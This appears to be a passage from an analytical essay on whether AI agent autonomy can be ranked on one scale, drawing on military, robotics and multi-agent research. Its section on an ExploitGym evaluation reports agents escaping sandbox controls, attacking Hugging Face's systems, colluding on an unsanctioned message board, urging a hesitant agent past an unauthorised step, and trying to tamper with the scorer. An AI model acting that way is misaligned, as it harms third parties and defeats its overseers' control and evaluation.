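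If each version orders 400 chairs, the buyer can find out within minutes and cancel. The clerk finds out within the hour and can only prevent the next mistake. The version that runs unattended for weeks therefore leaves the firm better protected against this mistake than the one with hourly check-ins. Since all four combinations are possible, we can't tell from how long an agent runs unattended whether anybody can recover from its failures, or the reverse.

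Sometimes recovery is impossible no matter who is responsible for it. Suppose an agent publishes documents one at a time and waits for a person to review each one after it is published. If the agent publishes a confidential file and strangers copy it within seconds, the person can stop the next publication but can't undo the disclosure. The agent takes only one action between check-ins, and making a second person responsible for recovery wouldn't help.

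The length of time an agent runs without a check-in affects a person's ability to notice failures more than their ability to act on them. A person who must look at every action can notice every failure, whereas a buyer on call will never hear of one if there are no reports or alarms. Firms that lengthen unattended runs therefore need another way to detect failures, such as the monitoring program. Duration and fallback responsibility are thus partly dependent, but that doesn't make one a substitute for the other.

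Fallback arrangements are also hard to rank. An agent could have nobody on call because it reliably detects and cancels its own bad orders, much as a level 4 car pulls over by itself, or because the firm never thought about failure. If more autonomy means less work for people, both kinds of agent get the highest value on this property, though only the first has any means of recovery.

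## Autonomy over goals and autonomy over methods

The invoice checker and the research agent could run unattended for equally long and have the same arrangements for failure, and Feng and colleagues' scale puts both at level 5. But the research agent has more goal-setting latitude, because it picks its own questions, while the firm decided that the invoice checker should look for mismatches.

Method latitude is how far an agent may choose the means to a goal somebody else set. An agent can have full permissions and still lack it. The invoice checker may take every action available to it without asking anyone, but its program fixes which actions it takes and in what order. The purchasing agent has some method latitude, because it can choose among the items on its list and decide when to order them.

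### Where researchers disagree about autonomy

Researchers who study multi-agent systems have disagreed since the 1990s about whether autonomy concerns goals or methods. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguished executive autonomy (over methods) from motivational autonomy (over goals) and argued that autonomy is a relation. In a set of lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) specifies that an agent x is autonomous from some y, for a goal g, in a context C. He treats executive autonomy as incomplete and reserves full autonomy for agents that have goals of their own.

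The purchasing agent, for example, is autonomous from the office manager in choosing the day of an order but not in raising its spending limit. If the manager freezes all spending in December, the agent is no longer autonomous even in choosing the day. On this view, we can't say how autonomous the agent is without specifying from whom, in doing what, and under what conditions.

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, disagree, writing that autonomy "either exists or it does not". They treat everything as an object. Some objects are agents, and some agents are autonomous. An object has features and possible actions. It becomes an agent when it serves a goal, even somebody else's, so a cup that holds a person's coffee is that person's agent. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that lead it to generate goals. Formally,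 an agent is an object with a non-empty set of goals, and an autonomous agent is an agent with a non-empty set of motivations.

In Luck and d'Inverno's account, some agents must generate their own goals from motivations, because if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. A motivation such as greed describes no particular state of the world, but it can lead to a goal that does, such as robbing a bank.

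Luck and d'Inverno's example shows how hard this test is to apply. Their robot fits tyres to cars, recharges when its battery runs low and pauses before it overheats. They call it autonomous because motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation generate these goals. But "hunger" means keeping the battery charged, which looks much like an ordinary goal that the designers chose. By their reasoning, a purchasing agent that orders paper whenever stock runs low might be autonomous too. Their paper doesn't settle such cases because it leaves open how motivations produce goals.

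*Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions* (Barber and Martin, 2002) treats autonomy as a matter of degree and gives an agent a separate degree for each of its goals. The degree depends on how free the agent's decisions about pursuing that goal are from intervention by other agents, human or software. Others can also affect an agent by changing its environment or its beliefs, but Barber and Martin leave these influences out of their main measure. They explain why people disagree about whether simple machines are autonomous with the example of a thermostat, which keeps a room at a given temperature on its own but does not choose the temperature. Anyone who wants an overall verdict on an agent's autonomy must therefore decide how much each goal matters.

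An earlier version of their account, from 1999, ties autonomy to an agent's share in decisions. As Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe summarise it in *Autonomy*, an agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that shares decisions has less as more agents take part, and one with no say has none. Luck and colleagues also report that Brainov and Hexmoor (2001) distinguish between autonomy from the user, autonomy from the environment and autonomy from a group of other agents. In *A model of absolute autonomy and power*, Hexmoor (2002) also modelled an absolute sense of autonomy, an agent's liberty over its own preferences.

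These accounts can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose the research agent still picks its questions from its own motivations, but staff now decide every step of each study. The unattended purchasing agent has an assigned goal but pursues it without interference. By Barber and Martin's definition, the purchasing agent has more autonomy for its goal than the research agent has for answering its questions. By Luck and d'Inverno's, only the research agent is autonomous, unless the purchasing agent's stock-keeping counts as a motivation. Luck and colleagues suggest that independence, which comes in degrees, can serve as a practical approximation of goal generation, but here it would wrongly rank the purchasing agent higher.

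### When a goal is also a means

Goals and methods are hard to distinguish because most goals are means to something else. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of ideas from Conte and Castelfranchi's book *Cognitive and Social Action*, describes autonomous agents as creating new goals to achieve goals they already have. Any agent that plans does this, so planning looks like a form of goal-setting.

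Suppose the research agent works in its sandbox on copies of a hospital's appointment records. Its work has three levels:

| Level | What the agent is doing | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain why patients miss appointments | Explain why operations start late |
| 2 | Find out whether text reminders reduce missed appointments | Find out whether poor bus connections increase them |
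| 3 | Compare the months before and after the reminders began | Compare clinics that send reminders with clinics that don't |

The question about reminders at level 2 is both a means to the explanation at level 1 and the goal of the comparison at level 3. Whether the agent sets a goal when it picks this question depends on its principal, the person or organisation it works for.

If the agent switches from studying reminders to studying bus connections, the hospital's director, who wants to know why patients miss appointments, will see a change of method. The head of the reminder programme, who paid for the run to find out whether reminders work, will think the agent abandoned its goal. If the agent still studies whether reminders work but compares clinics instead of months, the head of the programme will probably not mind, but an official who had promised a regulator the before-and-after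 comparison would say that the agent had not done its job.

One way to distinguish goals from methods is to ask whether the principal would object if the agent replaced a subgoal with another that served the goal above it equally well. If so, the subgoal was one of the principal's goals. Otherwise, it was only a method. If the principal has fixed the task down to level k, counting from the top, then a change at level k or above changes a goal, and a choice below level k is a choice of method. Here k is 1 for the director, 2 for the head of the programme and 3 for the official.

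"Picks its own questions" is therefore ambiguous. If the hospital told the agent only to do some useful research, the agent chose level 1 itself and has wide goal-setting latitude. If the director assigned level 1, then from the director's point of view the agent has only method latitude, though it makes the same choice at level 2 in both cases. Two assessors could agree on every fact about the agent and still rate its goal-setting latitude differently, unless they first agree on whose goals count and on the value of k.

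Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, divide autonomy in a way that fits this tree. An agent with executive autonomy only carries out a plan that someone else has fully specified. One with planning autonomy chooses its own plan for an assigned goal, and one with goal autonomy may have or find goals. They distinguish these from self-sufficiency, which means not depending on others for one's goals. They also warn that the client (whoever delegates the task) and the agent may interpret the same task at different levels of detail and come into conflict.

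Such conflicts can arise because the agent tries to be helpful. Suppose the office manager asks the purchasing agent for 20 boxes of paper. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the agent gives literal help if it orders exactly that, overhelp if it orders toner as well, and critical help if it gets the paper in a different way from the one requested. If it learns that the office will close next month and orders nothing, it gives hyper-critical help, because it sets aside the assigned goal to serve an interest that the manager overlooked.

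The agent has then moved up the tree and replaced a goal at level k with one that it inferred from above. The manager may be grateful, but if the manager had planned to send the paper to another branch, the agent has spoiled a plan it only partly knew. Falcone and Castelfranchi give this lack of coordination as one reason to object to an agent's initiative. Another is that the agent's role did not entitle it to change the task, even for the better.

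### Instructions that leave the goal open

Falcone and Castelfranchi call a delegation "closed" when the client specifies the task completely and "open" when the client leaves part of it to the agent. The client may leave open how to act, or whether and when to act. "Order 20 boxes of paper from this supplier when fewer than ten are left" is closed in both respects. "Order paper if we need it" leaves the agent to decide what counts as needing paper.

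Clients often have good reasons to leave parts of a task open. They may lack the local, up-to-date knowledge that a full plan would require. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that every task delegated to an autonomous agent is partly open, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. A client who delegates an open task also delegates the search for a plan and sometimes the choice between several plans.

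Other instructions leave the goal itself open. An agent told to "sort out our office supplies" must decide whether that means lower costs, fewer shortages or less waste before it can choose a method. Such instructions are underspecified, but *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) uses "underspecification" for how far a system can achieve a given goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. That definition concerns methods. When the goal is vague as well, the agent gains latitude to set goals without anyone having decided to grant it.

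A firm can easily give an agent freedom over goals without noticing. Its records might list the purchasing agent as having no such freedom, because nobody authorised it to set goals. If the firm then tells it to "sort out the supplies", the agent might buy the cheapest paper it can find or fill a storeroom with six months' stock. Each would be a reasonable way to achieve a goal that the firm never chose.

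The firm could have the agent state its interpretation and wait for approval before it starts. This works only for choices that the agent recognises as choices. An agent that assumes "sort out" means "make cheaper" may present a careful plan for cutting costs and never mention shortages, and the manager who approves the plan may not notice the omission either.

### The Hugging Face incident

People can set an agent a clear goal and still be harmed by the methods it uses to reach it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026),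 which investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's staff had chosen the task, which did not include attacking another company. Greenblatt reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. The harm therefore came from the agents' methods. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had found it. The version OpenAI used did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

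The difficulty of the goal seems to have contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. Permission to report failure might have helped these agents, though fixing their goal more firmly would not have.

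The incident is weaker evidence about method latitude than it appears, because nobody had permitted the agents to use these methods. The intrusion belonged to F, the set of actions that an agent can take but isn't permitted to. It shows that agents can do serious damage through their choice of means, but the remedy may be to restrict their access rather than their choice among permitted methods. OpenAI was also running the models under reduced safeguards, so we can't infer from the incident how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way.

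Some agents also departed from the goals that people had given them. OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns behind the incident. Some stopped considering what would help with their own task and began to gather access and information that might be useful to the group. When one agent hesitated because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline. On a task tree, access to outside systems would sit several levels below the assigned problem, as a means to solving it. For some agents, that access seems to have become the goal, although nobody had given them any freedom to set their own goals.

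Castelfranchi's 1995 paper proposed an architecture that might have made this harder. It gives an agent two filters against influence, one on what it believes and one on which goals it accepts. The OpenAI agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents, so working filters of this kind could have stopped some of them, but would not have stopped those that attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on their own task.

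The incident also supports Castelfranchi's point that autonomy is always autonomy from somebody. The agents evaded OpenAI staff's controls but deferred to one another, for instance by waiting when one asked the others to. By Barber and Martin's definition, an agent that lets other agents decide its subtasks loses autonomy. A single rating of such an agent could be high or low, depending on whether the assessor was rating its autonomy from the staff or from the other agents.

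### Agents that choose their own ends

An agent that chooses its own goals raises a different worry, because its goal can be harmful even if its methods are all acceptable. The research agent could decide to find out which patients are least likely to complain about a delayed operation. It would need only the records and statistical tools the hospital had already given it, so someone checking its individual actions would find nothing wrong.

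An assigned goal also gives people a standard for judging the agent's work. The office manager can tell whether the purchasing agent has finished by counting the boxes of paper. When the research agent picks its own question, it may also decide what counts as an answer and whether to go on to another question. People can still judge whether the work was worth doing, but they have no instruction to compare it with.

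Assigned goals are also easier to withdraw. Castelfranchi states in his slides that the value of a means derives from the value of its end. An agent that reasons this way will stop comparing suppliers if the manager cancels the order for paper. If an agent pursues an end for its own sake, there is no higher goal that somebody could cancel. Falcone and Castelfranchi exclude agents with goals of their own and analyse only conflicts that arise from an agent's wish to help. Luck and d'Inverno include such agents and describe their motivations as following inaccessible internal rules, which would make their goals hard to predict.

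Someone who cares more about methods can reply that a bad goal does no harm until the agent, or a person using its results, acts on it. If the sandbox really is closed, the research agent's findings about patients who don't complain can't hurt anyone until the hospital uses them. Limits on actions protect against both bad goals and bad plans, but a good goal gives little protection against bad plans, as ExploitGym showed.

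This reply is convincing when people can foresee the dangerous actions and block them, as they can with the purchasing agent. But some agents, such as a highly capable one with open internet access, have too many possible actions for anyone to list the dangerous ones. The goal then matters more, because it determines which of the unforeseen actions the agent will look for. Neither kind of latitude is always more dangerous, so a scale that always gave more weight to one would rank some agents incorrectly.

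### Why commanders leave the method open

People can also give an agent wide latitude over methods deliberately. In mission command, a practice common in Western armies, the commander sets the aim and explains the reason for it, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it. A captain ordered to keep the enemy from crossing a river before dawn may destroy the bridge, defend it or block the road to it. The commander leaves this choice to the captain because the captain can see the river and the situation may change faster than new orders can arrive. Falcone and Castelfranchi give much the same reason for open delegation to software agents.

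If the commander explains the reason for an order, the captain knows what to do when the order no longer makes sense. If its purpose is to protect a supply depot and the enemy turns towards a different bridge, the captain can move there without waiting for permission. The commander has fixed two levels of the task tree and lets the captain depart from the lower one to serve the upper one. So even here, the captain has some latitude over goals as well as methods, but only within the commander's larger purpose.

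Under mission command, the law of war and the rules of engagement still limit the choice of methods, and the practice relies on officers who have trained together and know what their commander would accept. Similarly, Falcone and Castelfranchi think a client should trust an agent's particular abilities rather than the agent as a whole. A firm might trust the purchasing agent to find the best price but not to judge whether a delivery is complete, and so delegate only the first task.

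The comparison with officers has limits, because a captain can usually recognise a forbidden act that no order mentions and must answer for committing one. During the ExploitGym tests, some agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but continued anyway. A firm that copies mission command without a comparable way to make its agents respect unstated limits will have to state more limits or enforce them by restricting what the agents can access.

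Mission command combines a narrow choice of aims with a wide choice of methods, but the reverse is also possible. A hospital could let the research agent pick any question about its records but require it to use a single approved statistical procedure. We therefore can't infer an agent's freedom over goals from its freedom over methods, or vice versa. The two still affect each other in practice, because an agent with only one procedure can choose only questions that procedure can answer, and an agent free to choose its methods also chooses the subgoals that come with them.

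## Why defence and robotics researchers rejected levels

The dispute over single ranks is older than today's AI agents. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy for its drones, ground robots and undersea vehicles. The advice came from a task force of retired senior officers, engineers and academics. The Board advises the Secretary of Defense independently and does not speak for the Department.

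The Board wanted the armed forces to use autonomy more. It found that they neglected proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, partly because commanders and operators didn't trust the machines, and it thought that talk of levels added to their fears. Its main concern was therefore whether levels help people design good systems. A scale that is useless for design could still give a buyer or regulator accurate information about a finished system.

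### Levels as a development plan

The Defense Science Board traces most military schemes to popular versions of Sheridan's early work. Sheridan's list gave people terms for how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment in a mission. The armed services turned such lists into roadmaps, in which a vehicle would move up the levels as engineers automated more of its functions.

A roadmap of this kind directs money and attention to the computer. Engineers can reach the next level by automating one more function, even if the operators can't tell what the vehicle is doing or take over when it meets something unexpected. The Board blames these roadmaps for brittle designs, which work well in the expected conditions but break down outside them, so extra staff have to compensate.

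This is a good reason not to plan by levels, but it doesn't show that the levels lack a real order. Minerals can be ranked by hardness, even though the ranking is no guide to the order in which to mine them. The Board also gives examples of bad designs but doesn't compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't, so it is hard to know how much of the damage the levels caused.

Carmakers may have made a similar mistake by treating numbered levels as steps to follow in order. According to the blog post *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, many people in car companies liked the idea of a progression because it meant their expertise in driver assistance was the right place to start. Almost all the firms outside the industry went straight to cars that drive themselves. This is one participant's opinion.

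### One vehicle at several levels

The Board also objected to giving each vehicle one level. Suppose a surveillance drone flies to an area, searches it and comes home. The numbers below are levels on Sheridan's ten-level list, in the version Williams reproduces in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a book for NATO policymakers.

| Function | Flight to the area | Search | Landing |
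|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 7: the drone steers itself and reports what it has done | 7: the same | 1: a pilot steers |
| Changing the route | 5: the drone suggests a change and makes it if a person approves | 5: the same | 1: the pilot decides |
| Pointing the camera | Not in use | 1: an operator points it | Not in use |

During the search, the drone is at levels 1, 5 and 7 at once. The list has no rule for choosing between the highest and the lowest, and the average of all three, about 4.3, means nothing on an ordinal scale. The answer would also change when the pilot took over to land. The Defense Science Board concludes that a system can be at more than one level at any stage of a mission, because its functions run at the same time and people and computers divide each one differently.

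One alternative is to rate a vehicle's functions instead of the vehicle as a whole. Williams recommends replacing the phrase "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions", and compares the older phrase to calling a vehicle "radio-enabled" now that almost every vehicle carries a radio. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, takes the same approach and sorts the functions of weapons into five areas: movement, self-maintenance, cooperation with people or other machines, battlefield intelligence and the use of force. A weapon that navigates by itself raises few legal or ethical problems, but one that chooses its own targets raises serious ones. A single rank for the weapon would not show which of these it does.

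Some scales for AI agents allow for such mixtures. The purchasing agent has a single level, 4, on Feng and colleagues' scale, although it needs approval for only some orders. But the level alone doesn't show which orders need approval.

Rating each function separately also causes problems. Williams describes a NASA scheme that rates a system at one of eight levels on each of four functions: observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. That allows 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, with no rule for ranking a system that is high on one function and low on another. Williams also warns that the ratings depend on how the analyst divides up the work. If changing the route counts as part of steering, the drone's steering is no longer clearly at level 7.

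The Defense Science Board describes autonomy as a continuum that runs from human control of every decision to the delegation of many functions under high-level supervision. The points on a continuum have an order even though there are no discrete steps, so the Board rejects levels without denying that autonomy can be ordered. Its objection to levels would apply equally to dividing temperatures into cold, warm and hot, which people do every day without much harm.

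### The framework that the Board offered instead

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers use three views of every system instead of levels. In the cognitive echelon view, they consider each rank of user in turn. An operator controls a vehicle and its sensors, a team leader plans the mission, and a commander assesses the wider situation. Software could take over part of any of these jobs.

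Under the mission dynamics view, designers decide who does what at the start of the mission, during the main task and at the end, and who adapts the plan when something unexpected happens. The drone in the table above would get a separate division of tasks for each phase instead of one level.

The trade space view covers five trade-offs that extra automation can upset:

| Trade-off | What can go wrong |
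|---|---|
| Best results in expected conditions or resilience in others | The system becomes brittle |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | People find it hard to abandon a bad plan |
| Central or distributed control | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Local or global view | Too much data slows decisions |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down |

The Board illustrates the first of these trade-offs with drone patrols. Planners expected 20 standing patrols for reconnaissance and target-finding. Demand rose to 85 round-the-clock patrols, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support a single patrol. The aircraft could do more than before, so commanders asked for more, and people had to do the work the aircraft could not. An autonomy level assigned to the aircraft would not show how many people supported each patrol.

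Designers can use these views to work out which decisions to make, but the views don't rank the resulting systems. A general who asks which of two drones needs less supervision would get a long description of each. The framework can replace a development roadmap, but it can't serve as a short label for comparing systems.

Perhaps for that reason, the Board's advice to drop levels spread further than the framework it proposed instead. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, cites the Board's rejection of levels but proposes three dimensions of a different kind. Williams summarises the Board's framework but recommends rating functions, and Boulanin mentions the Board in a footnote and adopts Scharre's dimensions. In November 2012, four months after the Board's report, the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting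 and attacking targets. The directive concentrates on one function, as the Board might have wished, but it doesn't use the three views. Researchers also continued to propose levels, as Feng and colleagues did in 2025.

### Competence and freedom

A year after the Board's report, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues endorsed its advice in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013) and added their own reasons. The two works are not fully independent, because the Board had drawn on research by David Woods, one of Bradshaw's co-authors. Bradshaw and colleagues criticise the ordering of levels more directly than the Board does.

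They argue that "autonomy" has two everyday senses. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. (Falcone and Castelfranchi use "self-sufficiency" in a different sense.) Each combination of high and low values brings its own problem:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| High self-directedness | Over-trust: the machine acts freely in situations it can't handle | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
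| Low self-directedness | Burden: people have to do much of the work | Under-reliance: people hold back a competent machine |

Bradshaw and colleagues' example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which had advanced abilities to act alone. NASA still had a large team of engineers manage them closely because a failure would have been so costly. The researchers treat this as an error, but it may have been sensible. A rover with a 99% chance of surviving each drive has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 drives (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and nobody can go to Mars to repair it. How much freedom a machine should have depends on the consequences of failure as well as on its competence.

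The paper advises designers to increase competence and freedom together, moving along the diagonal from the bottom left of the table to the top right. If every machine lay on that diagonal, one scale could order them all, because a machine with more freedom would also have more competence. That order fails for machines off the diagonal, including those that people trust too much.

Bradshaw and colleagues claim that levels "aren't consistently ordinal". For example, two versions of the database assistant might both move records from one database to another. One completes 95 of 100 jobs without help but needs approval for every command. The other completes only 40 without help but is allowed to work overnight without asking anyone. The first is more self-sufficient and the second is more self-directed, so neither is more autonomous overall unless someone decides how much each quality counts.

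This pair is a problem only for scales meant to measure both qualities. Self-sufficiency, as Bradshaw and colleagues use the word, is close to capability, which Feng and colleagues deliberately leave out of their levels. Their scale clearly ranks the version that works overnight as more autonomous, though the ranking doesn't show that this version fails most of the time.

Another pair of examples shows a problem within Sheridan's own list. Two versions of the purchasing agent use a supplier that accepts cancellations for two days. The first gives the office manager 30 seconds to veto each order in a pop-up, then places the order if there is no veto and sends no message afterwards. The second places each order immediately and then emails the manager. The list puts the first at level 6, because it allows a limited time for a veto, and the second at level 7, because it acts and then informs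 the person.

If each agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40 while the manager is at lunch, the manager will learn of only the second agent's order in time to cancel it. So if a higher level is supposed to mean less human control, the list has these two agents in the wrong order. The second agent is still more autonomous in the sense that it never waits for anybody, but the list can't be based on waiting alone, because levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns after the action. The list combines the chance to stop an action with the information that people get later, and a system can offer either without the other, so the claim of Bradshaw and colleagues holds here.

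Most of their other objections concern design. They argue that levels give engineers too little guidance, make simultaneous work look sequential and neglect teamwork between people and machines. They also argue that autonomy depends on context, since a thermostat that works well in a house is not built for outdoor use in Antarctica. An assessor could answer this last objection by stating the conditions that a level assumes, much as SAE International does for driving features.

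### The mine and the toaster

Scharre argues that people use "autonomy" for three separate ideas:

- The human–machine relationship is the part that a person plays while the machine works. A machine may stop and wait for a person, run while a person watches and can intervene, or run with nobody able to intervene.
- Complexity ranges from simple mechanical responses, through systems that follow programmed rules, to machines that learn or direct themselves.
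- The type of task is what the machine does without a person, such as steering a car or choosing its destination.

A land mine and a toaster show why the task matters. Both use a simple mechanical switch, and Scharre says nobody is in control of either once it is active. They therefore match in complexity and in their relationship to people, but a land mine can kill somebody, while a toaster browns bread.

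The comparison between a toaster and a mine works if the cook has left the room. A cook who stays can usually stop the toaster early, and so is supervising it by Scharre's own definitions, but a mine goes off as soon as the victim steps on it.

A defender of levels could accept this example and still conclude that the mine and the toaster have the same autonomy, and that the mine is more dangerous. The example counts against a single scale only if the danger of a task is part of autonomy rather than a separate fact about the machine. Scharre answers that calling a machine autonomous without naming the task is meaningless. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous in driving but not in choosing the destination.

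Thermostats are better evidence that a machine's complexity is separate from how closely people control it. An old mechanical thermostat, a programmable one and one that learns its owner's habits all do the same job while the owner is out, and they differ only in complexity. This undermines any scale that runs from simple machines under close control to complex machines under none, because a very simple machine, such as the mechanical thermostat or the invoice checker, can run without anyone watching.

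Scharre describes all three dimensions as spectrums, but types of task, such as killing or toasting bread, have no obvious order. We could rank tasks by risk or difficulty, but those rankings would often disagree. The type of task is therefore a set of categories rather than a scale, and merging the three dimensions into one number would first require turning tasks into quantities.

For the same reason, Scharre rejects the phrase "full autonomy". No military system will perform every possible task, and people will still choose each system's missions and set its limits. He suggests asking whether a system has enough autonomy for a particular job. An aircraft that can take off, fly between points and land on command has enough for some surveillance missions, although people still make the mission decisions.

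### Cutting a continuous space into blocks

Even a carefully designed set of levels gives different systems the same label. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller describes a level as a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between people and automation. In a later commentary, Miller argues that these relationships form a continuous space with many dimensions (abstract in ScienceGate's *continuous analog* listing for 2017). Any set of levels divides that space into blocks and leaves out the differences within each block.

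Miller's counterexample is an email filter that deletes messages containing known viruses without telling anyone, moves suspected spam to a folder the user can open, and leaves doubtful messages in the inbox with a warning. These actions are roughly at levels 10, 8 and 4 on Sheridan's list. Rating each function separately helps only a little, because the filter may also treat messages from the user's contacts more leniently than those from strangers. Miller says that a single category misrepresents even the separate stages of what such a system does.

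Levels can be useful even when the quantity they divide is continuous. Doctors sort blood pressure into bands because they know roughly which pressures bring which risks. Having several dimensions is a harder problem, because somebody must decide which differences to ignore. Feng and colleagues' level 5 includes both the invoice checker and the research agent, so knowing that an agent is at level 5 is enough to tell whether a user must take part, but not what the agent might try to do.

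Miller accepts that blocks can be very useful when they remove distracting detail, but objects that researchers don't yet understand how people interact with automation well enough to know which detail is distracting. They should therefore develop good models before defining levels. This argument doesn't rule out a sound scale later.

Miller wrote the commentary for a journal issue about an article by David Kaber, who had reviewed the problems of level schemes and called for better models. According to EE World Online, Sheridan replied in the same issue that a science of dividing work between people and automation may be unachievable, and that design will continue to rely mostly on experience and trial and error. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that levels help anyone design or operate highly automated systems. They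 questioned whether level schemes predict human performance well enough to guide design in complex workplaces, which experiments with different degrees of automation can help answer.

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) still proposed a scale in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, with ten levels from manual operation to full autonomy. The level depends on how a person and a robot share sensing, planning and acting in a particular task, so a robot can have different levels for different tasks. This avoids the problem with the surveillance drone. The scale is meant to help researchers study how people respond to robots, so nobody has to treat it as a plan for building them.

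A person, a robot or both together can do each of the three parts, sensing, planning and acting. That gives 3³ = 27 ways to share the work, so a ten-level scale still has to leave out at least 17. For example, a chess program whose user types in the position and moves the pieces by hand does all the planning but none of the sensing or acting. It has no obvious place on a scale that runs from manual operation to full autonomy. Researchers who study household robots may never meet such a case, and then the omission would not affect their work.

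### Autonomous or supervised, with nothing between

Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, a column for the vertical-flight industry, rejects levels of autonomy on the grounds that a single scale contains too many distinctions, whereas most critics think it contains too few. In Newman's view, a machine performs any given task either autonomously or under supervision. Automation can have levels, and autonomy is the highest of them. Luck and d'Inverno also treat autonomy as all-or-nothing, but they define it by the agent's motivations rather than by supervision.

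Newman defines supervision as watching with both the ability and the willingness to intervene. A machine is therefore autonomous when the person watching it can't intervene, and also when someone could intervene but isn't watching. Autonomy then depends on the user as well as the machine or, as Newman puts it, "the developer creates automation, and the user grants autonomy". An operator who trusts a drone may let it fly unsupervised, for example, while one who doesn't may supervise the same drone.

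This view explains how a drone can seem partly autonomous. It might take off, cross open country and land without supervision, while an operator supervises it through bad weather. Each task is either autonomous or supervised, but the mission includes both kinds. The Defense Science Board comes close to this view when it counts as autonomous any capability that people delegate to a machine.

If Newman is right, a scale could still rank some missions by which of their tasks run without supervision. One drone would clearly be more autonomous than another if it did everything without supervision that the other did, and something else as well. But if one drone only navigates without supervision and another only lands without it, neither is more autonomous in this sense. Counting tasks wouldn't show which is more autonomous, because an engineer can call landing one task or divide it into approach,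 descent and touchdown.

The two-value view also handles degrees of supervision poorly. One operator might watch a single drone with a hand on the stop button, while another watches 40 drones and needs a minute to reach the right control. Both are supervising, and Newman would give the same answer for both, although the second operator will miss failures that the first would catch.

By Newman's test, the purchasing agent is autonomous for most of each hour, while nobody is watching, and supervised for the few minutes when someone reads its report and is ready to act. The unattended purchasing agent is autonomous all the time. To describe the difference between them, Newman would have to add how long each unsupervised stretch lasts, which is a matter of degree.

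## Whether autonomy is one property or several

Newman's two values need at least one further measure beside them, and critics of single ranks would add several, because they think autonomy was never one property. Their argument has four premises:

1. Action scope, permissions, duration without check-in, goal-setting latitude and fallback responsibility are distinct properties.
2. Each of them can change while the other four stay fixed.
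3. They do differ separately in real agents.
4. Each belongs to what people mean by "autonomy".

If all four premises are true, people who call an agent autonomous are talking about several things at once. The last premise is necessary because an agent's price and release date can also vary separately from everything else about it, but nobody counts price or release date as autonomy.

### Five changes to one purchasing agent

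Properties can be distinct even if their definitions overlap, so the overlap here doesn't refute the first premise. Permissions are part of the action scope, and an agent with no permissions has to stop before every action, which determines how many actions it takes between check-ins. Similarly, a country's adults are part of its population, but we need two numbers to report the size of both groups.

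The trouble with the first premise is that it establishes very little. The side of a square and its area are distinct properties, yet anyone who knows one can work out the other. Critics therefore need the second premise, which a few changes to the purchasing agent can illustrate:

| Property | A change that leaves the other four as they were |
|---|---|
| Action scope | The bank raises the credit on the payment account, but the agent's spending limit stays the same |
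| Permissions | The firm takes toner off the list and tells the agent never to order it |
| Duration without check-in | The agent reports every two hours instead of every hour |
| Goal-setting latitude | The agent may decide whether to aim for low prices or for fewer shortages |
| Fallback responsibility | The buyer on call loses the power to cancel orders, and nobody else gets it |

These changes are not possible for every agent. The invoice checker is already permitted to do everything it can do, so the firm can't broaden its permissions without first widening its scope. The second premise is therefore false if read strictly. But for each property, there could be two agents that differ only in that property, and this weaker premise is enough for the argument.

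Human height is a harder case for the critics. The lengths of a person's legs and the rest of the body can vary separately, and both are part of height, but height is still one quantity. We can add the two lengths because they have the same unit. So all four premises could be true of autonomy without ruling out a single number.

The critics can reply that the five properties don't come with a rule for combining them. One is a set of actions, another is a number of hours, and another is a duty that somebody may or may not have. Anyone who wants to combine them has to propose a rule and defend it. A rank could also work without a rule if real agents followed a cumulative pattern, in which an agent's level was enough to work out the other values. That depends on the third premise.

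### Three products from the AI Agent Index

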